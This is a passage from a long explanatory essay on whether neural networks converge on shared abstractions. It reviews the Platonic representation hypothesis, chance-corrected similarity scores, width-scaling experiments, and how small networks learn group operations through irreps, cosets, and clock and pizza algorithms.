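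### Shared pressures or a shared world

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* turns provisos like Harwood's into a theory that learners converge when they have similar data, pressures and goals, and when only a limited range of solutions will work. Even the resemblance between sharks and dolphins depends on both having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look very different.

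On this account, the more two learners share, the more abstractions they should have in common. Aliens who live under the same physics should discover arithmetic, geometry and causal structure. If they are also about our size and act in similar surroundings, they should have concepts like "container" and "obstacle". We should expect them to have "chair", "money" and "promise" only if they study the Earth or learn from human data. This account is more informative than a list of which learners are in the class, because it also predicts which abstractions learners will stop sharing first as they become less alike.

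The post's main evidence for this dependence on the learner comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about normal photographs of apples, but a barely noticeable change to the pixels can make it classify an apple as a toaster. Fort and at least one colleague trained classifiers on several versions of each picture at different resolutions and required consistent answers across them. People could understand the changes needed to fool these classifiers. Making one classify an elephant as a dinosaur, for example, meant adding green skin and spikes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on the architecture having some constraint of this kind, even when the data are ordinary internet pictures.

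This counts against attributing every divergence to limited size, because the remedy was a different design. It counts less against the natural abstraction hypothesis as a whole. A defender could reply that real objects look larger or smaller as we move towards or away from them, so the world does favour concepts that work at every scale, and ordinary classifiers were under too little pressure to learn them. McDougall's 2021 summary discussed a similar case, in which image classifiers relied on texture where people rely on shape. McDougall suggested that this was partly because the classifiers were trained on still photographs, whereas people evolved with moving scenes. A commenter blamed the architecture, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture and so favours repeating patterns. Either explanation may be right, but each adds a condition to the hypothesis after the divergence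 was found.

Animals let us compare learners with very different brains. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote Jan Kirchner's summary that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to particular orientations, such as those of edges. The layout of these neurons varies more, forming a pinwheel pattern on the surface of the visual cortex in some animals but not in others. We would expect this if the environment favours a concept but doesn't determine its physical arrangement. However, all these animals have to navigate by sight, so similar pressures would explain the result equally well.

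One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that the two hypotheses differ. In this commenter's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and space, and these are nearly universal. If convergence required learners to share more than that, the natural abstraction hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. Stated this way, the disagreement can be tested. Learners that face these two pressures in the same environment should converge even if their architectures differ. Agreement between networks of the same design can't settle it, since both hypotheses predict that agreement.

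### Three decoders and an encoder

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, made a small comparison of this kind, first posted in August 2026 and since revised. He took three causal language models, in which the representation of a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. They were Qwen2-0.5B from Alibaba, Phi-3-mini from Microsoft and Mistral-7B from Mistral AI. The fourth model was Google's FLAN-T5-base. He used its encoder, the part that reads the input, which takes account of the words on both sides. He then compared the models' representations of pairs of related concepts and pairs of synonyms, using the two similarity scores that disagreed about networks A, B and C. In the middle layers, the scores were:

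| | Centred kernel alignment | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Two causal models | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| A causal model and FLAN-T5 | 0.013 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

Every pair of causal models had a higher centred kernel alignment score than any pair that included FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concluded that architectural family seemed to predict similarity on this measure better than the developer or the origin of the training data. The two groups' ranges of mutual nearest-neighbour scores overlap almost completely, and he called the evidence inconclusive.

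The first result is weaker than it looks. Each of the four models has a different developer, so no pair shows how similar two models from the same developer would be. The centred kernel alignment scores are also strange. Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 scored 0.013 to 0.015 after training, but 0.81 to 0.82 as untrained networks with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large activations, which can dominate the score much as the gap between the gear and the plants did in the earlier example. Mutual nearest neighbours gave more sensible scores, 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained pair and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained one, so it is more trustworthy than centred kernel alignment, the measure that separated the two architectures.

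FLAN-T5 was also the only encoder, and it had a different training objective from the causal models, so its low scores may not be due to its bidirectional attention. A better test would train several encoders and several causal models of the same size on the same text. It would also need a measure that reliably rates trained networks as more alike than random ones.

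## Whether divergence shrinks as models grow

If two models represent the world differently because they lack capacity, the difference should disappear once both have enough, but it need not shrink steadily as capacity grows. In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the learners that saw opposite mixtures of animals and plants agreed when they had two dimensions, differed with three and agreed again with four.

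The expected rise in similarity also depends on how differently the learners rank the abstractions. If two equally large learners acquire abstractions from the common stock at random, the fraction of each one's abstractions that the other also has grows in proportion to how many each acquires. If they acquire them in the same order, they share all of them at any size. Since Liu and colleagues found that language models learn skills in a fairly similar order, a defender should probably expect only a modest rise.

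To test whether larger models have more similar representations, most researchers have compared public models, which differ in training data and much else besides size. A few have trained networks that differ only in width.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are also partial views of the world, and a good enough learner should learn the same model of the world from either. The hypothesis concerns the geometry of whole representations rather than separate abstractions, so evidence for it supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only indirectly.

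One of their arguments is about capacity:

1. Some representation is the best possible one for the training objective.
2. A small network cannot compute it and settles for the best representation within its reach. Two small networks with different designs have different reaches, so they settle in different places.
3. Larger networks can reach more representations. Once both can reach the best one, good training leads both to it.

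The argument that larger models converge depends on enough data, training that finds the optimum, and objectives whose optima are similar. Huh and colleagues also note that a large network can compute many complicated representations that fit the data equally well, so greater capacity could just as easily increase divergence. They answer that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that this bias strengthens with size. Greater capacity is therefore a reason to expect convergence only in combination with this bias.

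They also proved convergence for an idealised world of separate events, each with exactly one photograph and one caption. The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. It ends up with representations f(a) and f(b) of observations a and b such that

f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where the fraction is how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance, and c is a constant. If oaks and squirrels appear together four times as often as chance would produce, the logarithm is 1.39 for photographs and captions alike. A caption that leaves out the squirrel breaks the argument. For such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest that similarity can rise only to a ceiling set by the information the inputs share and by the capacity of each model. Adding parameters raises only the second of these limits.

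The Platonic Representation Hypothesis first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring similarity by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 test tasks were more similar to each other than weaker models were. This is weak evidence about capacity, because 49 of the models shared one 18-layer design and another 12 shared one 50-layer design. Within each group, the models differed in training but not in size.

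The main experiment compared language models from three families with several kinds of vision model. The language models received the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images, and the vision models received the images. Huh and colleagues scored each pair of models by the fraction of nearest neighbours they shared, using the best-matching pair of layers. The score rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict web text, but it reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten for unrelated representations. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They had first tried centred kernel alignment, which showed only a very weak trend even between models of the same modality.

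### How chance can raise a score with size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. One cause is layer width. If two networks produce unrelated, normally distributed activations, with d values for each of n inputs, their centred kernel alignment averages about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for layers of 128 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours does not depend on width; it is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared for each input.

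The other cause is depth. Deeper models look more similar when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because the best of many chance scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibration:

1. Shuffle the captions many times, so that the photographs have the wrong ones, and recompute the score each time, including the search for the best pair of layers.
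2. Find the threshold t that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
3. Replace the observed score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with zero if s is below t.

Suppose that a small language model scores 0.30 against a vision model, with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.36, with a threshold of 0.20. After calibration, the large model scores lower than the small one, at 0.20 compared with 0.22.

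Gröger et al. applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models from the families that Huh et al. had used. They measured how strongly a language model's ability correlated with its similarity to vision models. When they measured similarity by linear centred kernel alignment, calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. When they used mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on overall geometry or the exact distances between neighbours. You et al. tested a range of tolerances and found much the same result for distances.

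A similar trend for neighbours appeared between language models and video models, but only for the two larger video models. With smaller ones, similarity stayed low however large the language model was. We should expect this if the less capable model in a pair limits how similar the two can be.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion about overall geometry. The chance score of centred kernel alignment varies from layer to layer, because it depends on how many directions the layer's activations vary in. When the calibration searches all the layers, its threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that produced the observed score. In the example above, the large model's 0.36 might come from a middle layer whose own threshold is 0.10, while the 0.20 threshold comes from a different layer. Calibrated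 against the middle layer's own threshold, the large model would score 0.29 and keep its lead.

For the first LLaMA family of language models, calibrating the maximum score across layers changed the trend between size and centred kernel alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend stayed positive after calibration when Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either at middle depth or at the end. Mutual nearest neighbours avoids this dependence on how layers are chosen because its chance score is the same at every layer. For these models, there is therefore good evidence that agreement about neighbours grows with ability, but it is still unclear whether agreement about overall geometry does.

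### Ten neighbours among fifteen million images

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that comparing two models' ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images reveals much. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

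The researchers kept the same 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection in which the models looked for neighbours. For one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, the shares of common neighbours were:

| Images in the collection | Ten nearest | Single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1 per cent of the collection's size. But in a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, which tests only broad categories. More capable language models also had a much smaller advantage in a collection of a million images, and even with the original 1,024 images, the rise in score with ability levelled off for recent models.

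Shi and colleagues reply that using a fixed number of neighbours makes the test stricter as the collection grows. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line one kilometre long, and two models disagree by about a metre on where each input belongs. With 1,000 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours lie within five metres, so the models largely agree about them. With a million inputs, the ten nearest lie within five millimetres, so the same disagreement makes the two models' lists of neighbours almost unrelated, even though the models have not changed.

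This explains at least part of the collapse. The collapse is still informative, because Koepke and colleagues found that two models of the same modality stayed similar as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap falls to zero only when one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, and the results for language and vision fit that case. Language and vision models therefore seem to share broad categories but differ in fine detail.

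Limited capacity doesn't obviously explain that difference. If a caption doesn't mention a car's pose, a language model that reads it can't represent the pose, however many parameters it has. A defender of the hypothesis can still attribute the difference to missing information, but must then predict that better captions will increase agreement and that larger models will not. Koepke and colleagues report that neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced fine-grained agreement.

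### Newer models and better captions

Captions do affect whether the trend with ability appears. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models, including recent ones, with the vision model DINOv3. They measured ability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and similarity by mutual nearest neighbours, again with k = 10 and 1,024 images:

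| Image collection | Captions | Correlation between ability and similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| WIT | Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI | Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened | About a tenth of the original length | 0.59 |

The trend on DOCCI remained after calibration. It also remained when the captions were drastically shortened, so Herbst and colleagues attribute it to clean and informative descriptions rather than to length. The differences between the collections are less certain than they look, because with 21 models the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap heavily, from about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and from about 0.04 to 0.74 for WIT.

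This result counters the claim that the trend had ended, but the collection of 1,024 images tests only coarse agreement. On DOCCI and another collection with human-written captions, the best pairs of separately trained language and vision models shared just over 30 per cent of their neighbours, while pairs of models of the same modality shared about 50 per cent.

Herbst and colleagues also reduced the activations to their leading principal components and found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between language and vision models. The language models' activations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, so insufficient width is unlikely to be why a language model fails to learn what it could share with a vision model. The model might still have too few parameters to compute those 100 dimensions from the text.

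### More alike on the problems they fail

All these trends link similarity to success across models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) instead compared similarity across individual problems, giving 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. It called a problem hard if at most four models solved it and easy if at least ten did. The average centred kernel alignment between models was 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity (k = 5) was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584.

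At first sight, this is the opposite of what the capacity explanation predicts. Suppose models fail because each lacks some of the abstractions a problem requires, and different models lack different ones. Their representations should then differ most on the problems they fail and agree on the problems they solve, since they should all have the abstractions those problems require.

The explanation can accommodate the result if the models all lack the same abstractions. Two learners with only two dimensions both fail to separate the canary from the salmon, and they represent the pair in the same way. With a third dimension, they may begin to answer some questions correctly and also to differ. But divergence would then no longer be a sign of missing capacity, because models that lack capacity would agree. This account also doesn't explain why models with enough capacity should differ more.

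Other details fit the capacity explanation poorly. When Usama and Chang added models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the gap between hard and easy problems fell only from 0.067 to 0.062. A gap due to limited capacity should have narrowed more, although two large models are a small sample. Similarity also fell within the models. It was 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. Model size cannot explain this drop, because each model has the same number of parameters in both comparisons.

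Usama and Chang's own explanation involves attention, the operation that sets how much each part of the text contributes to a Transformer's representation of a word. Hard problems tended to produce more diffuse attention. Averaging over most of the text gives similar results in any model, whereas focused attention reflects what a particular model has learned. The evidence is a moderate correlation (0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value) across six models, and they did not test whether changing the attention would change the similarity.

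The pattern also depends on the subject. The gap was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must resemble each other. We would expect this under the natural abstraction hypothesis, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

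Their scores are also hard to interpret without calibration. Each score is based on about 200 problems with thousands of activations per problem, and centred kernel alignment can be high by chance under these conditions. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained models scored 0.612. Mutual nearest neighbours has a chance score of only about 0.02 here, and it shows the main gap in the same direction. But it was also higher for untrained models than for trained ones, at 0.592 against 0.435. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the shared Transformer design, and training made these models less similar.

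### What public models cannot separate

None of these surveys isolates capacity. A laboratory that builds a larger model usually also gives it more text and a newer training recipe. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection to causal claims based on released models in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, noting that architecture, data, recipe and scale all vary together. Ability is also a poor substitute for size. Among Usama and Chang's models, one with 2.6 billion parameters solved 64.8 per cent of the problems, and one with 14 billion solved 51.0 per cent. A trend across public models can show that similarity rises with ability, as the capacity explanation requires, but more or better data could produce the same trend.

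Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found evidence that data matter separately from model size. They compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, on common English words. Each pair of models agreed more about a word's neighbours when the word was more frequent. The drop in agreement for rarer words fitted an error proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. Model size was constant within each pair because the same two models were compared on every word. Rare words may differ from common ones in other ways, such as in how a model splits them into pieces, but the result is a good reason not to attribute every difference between models to a shortage of parameters.

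Comparisons with the brain hold one learner fixed while the other grows. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans, mostly by fitting a linear function from a model's activations to brain activity. Several found that larger language models predicted brain activity better. But larger models also give the linear function more inputs, which can improve its predictions even if the model has learned nothing. One of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

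Chen and colleagues trained small networks, and their results show why anyone who explains divergence by limited capacity has to say which kind of capacity is missing. A network that compressed everything it had read into 64 numbers got 99.4 per cent of exact-retrieval questions wrong. With one added attention layer, which gave it access to the whole text, it made no errors. That layer also added memory, so the two versions were not matched on resources, but the original network was short of accessible memory rather than parameters.

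### Experiments that change only the width

A cleaner experiment keeps the data, task and training procedure fixed, varies the number of units per layer, and trains several networks of each width from different random starting weights. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio reported in 2018 that representations were more similar across wide networks trained this way than across narrow ones. Kornblith and colleagues found the same in 2019 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In their networks, similarity levelled off at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones.

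These experiments support the capacity explanation more directly than any survey, since more data cannot have caused the rise in similarity. They don't show that the wider networks learned more of the same abstractions, because chance similarity scores can also rise with width, and both studies predate the calibration procedure of Gröger and colleagues.

Bangachev and colleagues offer a third reading, in which the rise is real but involves no new abstractions. They describe each representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other, which distorts the similarity between the representations of different inputs. A wider layer can fit directions that are closer to perpendicular, so the distortion shrinks and two networks with the same attributes look more alike. They estimated these directions in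 30 public models using sparse autoencoders and found that the directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models. The raw activations for different inputs were not closer to perpendicular, so the wider models had not simply spread all their representations further apart.

If this reading is right, some divergence between narrow networks comes from features sharing directions rather than from missing abstractions. Guo and colleagues' simulations of superposition suggest that both can happen, since the narrow layers dropped some features and stored the rest in overlapping directions.

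Later experiments with real networks show that more width does not always reduce divergence. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) varied width and depth and found that when a network was large relative to its training set, many successive layers had almost the same representation, dominated by a single principal component. Outside this block of layers, networks of different widths and depths often had similar representations, but the block itself differed from one network to the next. Here the extra capacity created a new divergence. Because that divergence depended on the size of the training set, it is another reason to vary data and width separately.

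*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (Vyas et al., 2023) compared networks of different widths, scaling the training procedure so that they would learn features in comparable ways. On a simple image task, sufficiently wide networks made nearly the same predictions throughout training, and their internal representations were consistent across widths. On harder tasks, including language modelling, narrower networks diverged more from wider ones as training continued. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removed the part of the difference that varied with the random starting weights, but the average still performed worse than a single wide network.

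This last result fits the capacity explanation well, because the narrow networks shared a shortfall that different starting weights could not fix. It also means that narrow networks can closely resemble one another while all lacking something a wide network has. To test whether limited capacity causes a divergence, researchers therefore need to compare narrow networks with wide ones as well as with each other, and check whether the narrow network's abstractions are a subset of the wide network's.

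## Divergence between networks of the same size on the same task

When two networks of the same size are trained on the same data for the same time, a difference in capacity can't explain why their representations differ. Both may lack the capacity to learn all the abstractions, so which ones each learns depends on chance. Or both may have capacity left over, but stop learning new abstractions once they have enough for the task. These cases are much easier to tell apart when we can list the task's possible abstractions in advance.

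Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used such a task, combining the elements of a mathematical group. They distinguished two versions of the idea that networks converge. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features. Under weak universality, networks follow common principles, but the particular features each one learns are somewhat arbitrary. The subset claim, set out in an analysis that Chan also co-wrote, requires only that networks learn features from one fixed set, and different networks may learn different ones.

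### Modular addition as a group

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and moving the brackets doesn't change the result. For example, the numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. Here 100 + 20 = 7, adding 0 changes nothing, and adding 93 undoes adding 20.

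In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For addition modulo 113, a matrix that rotates by a/113 of a full turn can represent the number a. The number 100 is then a rotation of 318.6 degrees and 20 a rotation of 63.7 degrees. Together they make 382.3 degrees, which is equivalent to 22.3 degrees, the rotation for 7, and 7 is 100 + 20 modulo 113.

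An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that doesn't split into smaller ones that work independently. The short name also distinguishes it from a network's internal representations. Every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreps, much as every whole number is a product of primes. For addition modulo 113, 56 irreps represent each number a as a rotation by ka/113 of a turn, where the frequency k runs from 1 to 56. The remaining irrep is trivial and isn't useful, because it treats all numbers alike. Mathematicians could list the 56 useful irreps before anyone had trained a network.

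### The proposed algorithm

Nanda and other colleagues had already worked out how a small Transformer adds numbers modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues generalised their explanation to any finite group. To combine a and b, a network that uses an irrep ρ:

1. converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab);
3. scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

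The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which leaves everything unchanged, and this happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition the score is

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

A single frequency is enough in principle, but the nearest wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 1, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.9985 for its neighbours. If a network adds the cosines for k = 1 and k = 10, the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one grows from 0.0015 to 0.15. Many other pairs of frequencies work just as well, so a network needs a few frequencies but can choose them in many ways.

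Chughtai and colleagues tested the account most closely on the 120 permutations (reorderings) of five objects. This group has seven irreps. The trivial irrep and sign are both 1 × 1, and sign is +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. Standard and standard-sign use 4 × 4 matrices, two others use 5 × 5 and the last uses 6 × 6. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs.

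In the main network, the scores for sign and standard accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Discarding the remaining variation reduced the loss (the measure of error in training) by 70 per cent. Standard made up 93 per cent of the network's encoding of its inputs and sign the other 7, whereas in an untrained network they would make up about 13 and 1 per cent. Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked with standard and seven with sign, while two were inactive. When the researchers removed the standard version of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 120 answers.

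These neurons could have mixed several irreps but didn't, which is good evidence for discreteness on this task. The list of irreps alone proves little, because any function on a group is a combination of the group's irreps. The evidence for the second step was weaker, because the product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues didn't fully explain how the neurons multiply matrices.

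### Different selections from one menu

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with four sets of random starting weights for each design. The table lists the irreps that some of these networks learned, in order. The addition networks are Transformers, and the permutation networks have the simpler design with one hidden layer.

| Run | Addition modulo 113 (frequencies) | Permutations of five objects | Permutations of six objects |
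|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | 5d-b, standard-sign, 5d-a, standard |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | sign, standard | sign, standard, 5d-b |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b, standard |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | sign, standard | sign, 5d-b, standard-sign, standard |

Only one frequency, 56, appears in more than one of the addition networks. If each had drawn its frequencies at random, we would expect the six possible pairs of networks to share 1.3 frequencies in total. The simpler networks had between 10 and 15 frequencies each, and their six pairs shared 14, compared with about 16 expected by chance. (Many of those frequencies are double another on the same list, which the ReLU function can produce as a by-product, so the number of separate selections was probably smaller.)

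Random selection makes sense here because nothing about the task favours one frequency over another. Since 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other and leaves the rules of addition intact.

Networks like these can look entirely unrelated when compared by centred kernel alignment. If each network encodes the 113 numbers using only its own frequencies, all at equal strength, the alignment between two of them is s/√(m₁m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are how many frequencies each has and s is how many they share. The first and third Transformers would score 1/√12, or about 0.29. Every other pair would score zero, although all four networks solve the same problem with the same kind of feature.

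Which irreps a network learned was less random for permutations, where the irreps differ in more than their labels. In 50 runs with five objects, networks learned sign and standard most often. They learned standard-sign and the two 5 × 5 irreps less often, each at about the same rate, and none learned the 6 × 6 irrep. Networks most often learned two irreps. The order of learning also varied. With six objects, the second network learned standard before 5d-b, and the third and fourth learned it after. The first network never learned sign.

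These results fit the subset claim and contradict strong universality. They also differ from the quantization model, in which a network with more quanta makes smaller errors. Among the eight permutation networks in the table, those with more irreps had a higher loss on new pairs. With five objects, the two networks with two irreps had losses between 0.000002 and 0.000003, while the one with four had a loss of 0.00003. With six objects, the loss was 0.000014 with three irreps and 0.00009 with five. All these losses are tiny, but they suggest that irreps can substitute for each other, so a network gains little from learning more of them.

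### Irreps or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the permutation experiments and reached a different explanation. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that leave object 1 in place. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to position 5.

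On their account, a neuron checks whether the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, such as the set of permutations that send object 1 to position 5. One permutation sends object 1 to some position, and the other sends whatever is in some position to position 5. The combination sends object 1 to position 5 only if these two positions are the same. The neuron assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible positions in one permutation and the opposite numbers in the other, then adds the two. If the sum is zero, the positions match. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any permutation.

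Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which detects any sum other than zero, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account, unlike the matrix account, predicts this improvement. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep. They also showed that the outputs would match the traces even without matrix multiplication, because in simple cases the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the trace.

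The matrix and coset accounts differ on how many features a network could learn and on which networks count as alike. The group of permutations of five objects has seven irreps but 156 subgroups, and the group for ten objects has 42 irreps and about 30 million subgroups. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for one subgroup of order 10 used different irreps in different runs but behaved identically. Two such networks have different features on the matrix account and the same feature on the coset account.

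In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed that, for individual neurons, the two apparently rival descriptions are both true but partial descriptions of one solution. The standard irrep moves five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space onto one another. A neuron whose value is the position of one of these arrows along a line uses a single irrep and has the same value throughout each coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form, whichever irrep it uses.

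How the neurons work together is less settled. Wu and colleagues turned their unified explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. That minimum was at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks trained on five objects. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. However, 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit the unified explanation either, because they lacked some of the neurons it requires or because their neurons didn't all use the same line. Those with inconsistent lines tended to have higher losses and larger weights, so they had probably settled on a poorer solution. All 100 networks had the same training data, so differences in starting weights were enough to produce this variety.

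### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute concerns modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two ways a network can combine numbers it has placed around a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a clock network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the inputs together, while a pizza network simply adds the coordinates of the two points.

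Suppose that the numbers are the hours on a clock face, with 0 at 0 degrees and 30 degrees between neighbours. Three pairs that add up to 6 give these results:

| Pair | Clock: angle and length | Pizza: angle and length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 180°, 1 | 90°, 2 |
| 1 and 5 | 180°, 1 | 90°, 1 |
| 0 and 6 | 180°, 1 | no angle, 0 |

The clock algorithm places every pair of inputs that adds up to 6 at the position for 6. The pizza algorithm averages the two input vectors, which gives a vector at half that angle that gets shorter as the inputs move apart. When the inputs are opposite each other, their vectors cancel and the average no longer indicates the answer.

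Wu and colleagues note that this weakness forces a pizza-like network to use several frequencies, even though a single frequency gives every number its own position. Modulo 113, two inputs 56 apart produce an arrow only 0.03 long at frequency 1 but almost 2 long at frequency 2. A second frequency can therefore cover the cases where the first fails.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the exact theorem, we can identify a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 3. A prime modulus has no such divisors, but a network can use approximate ones. In a pizza network for addition modulo 59, neurons of frequency 15 peaked about every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so a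 neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. A clock network showed the same pattern. Several groups of neurons with different spacings together identify the answer.

Clock and pizza networks therefore group numbers in the same way but combine their inputs differently. Zhong and colleagues' measures can still distinguish them, for example by testing whether the output depends on the distance between the inputs. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which summaries learners use, so the grouping of numbers matters more here. However, the frequencies still vary under the unified account, and two clock networks can have none in common.

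### Why the selections differ

Early stopping explains some differences during training but probably not the final ones. In the main network for five objects, sign appeared after about 250 passes through the data and standard after about 50,000. If training had stopped at 10,000 passes, the network would have had only sign, which cannot solve the task on its own. But the networks in the table trained for 250,000 passes. By then, the main network's loss was so low that its remaining errors exerted about 1/400,000 of the pressure they had at the start. Very little was pushing it towards an alternative, as with the network that learned to recognise oaks by their bark.

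Chughtai and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons. Many of the smaller networks failed to solve the task. Among those that succeeded, width had no noticeable effect on which irreps they learned, except that some narrow networks learned the sign irrep early and later discarded it to make room for a larger one. This exception looks like the result of limited capacity. The Transformers had 512 neurons in their hidden layer, yet consistently learned fewer irreps than the simpler networks.

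Capacity may still affect how common each irrep is. Wu and colleagues calculated how many neurons a network needs to use standard or standard-sign in full, and the same method gives figures for the others:

| Irrep (five objects) | Matrix size | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 25 |
| First 5 × 5 irrep | 5 × 5 | 36 |
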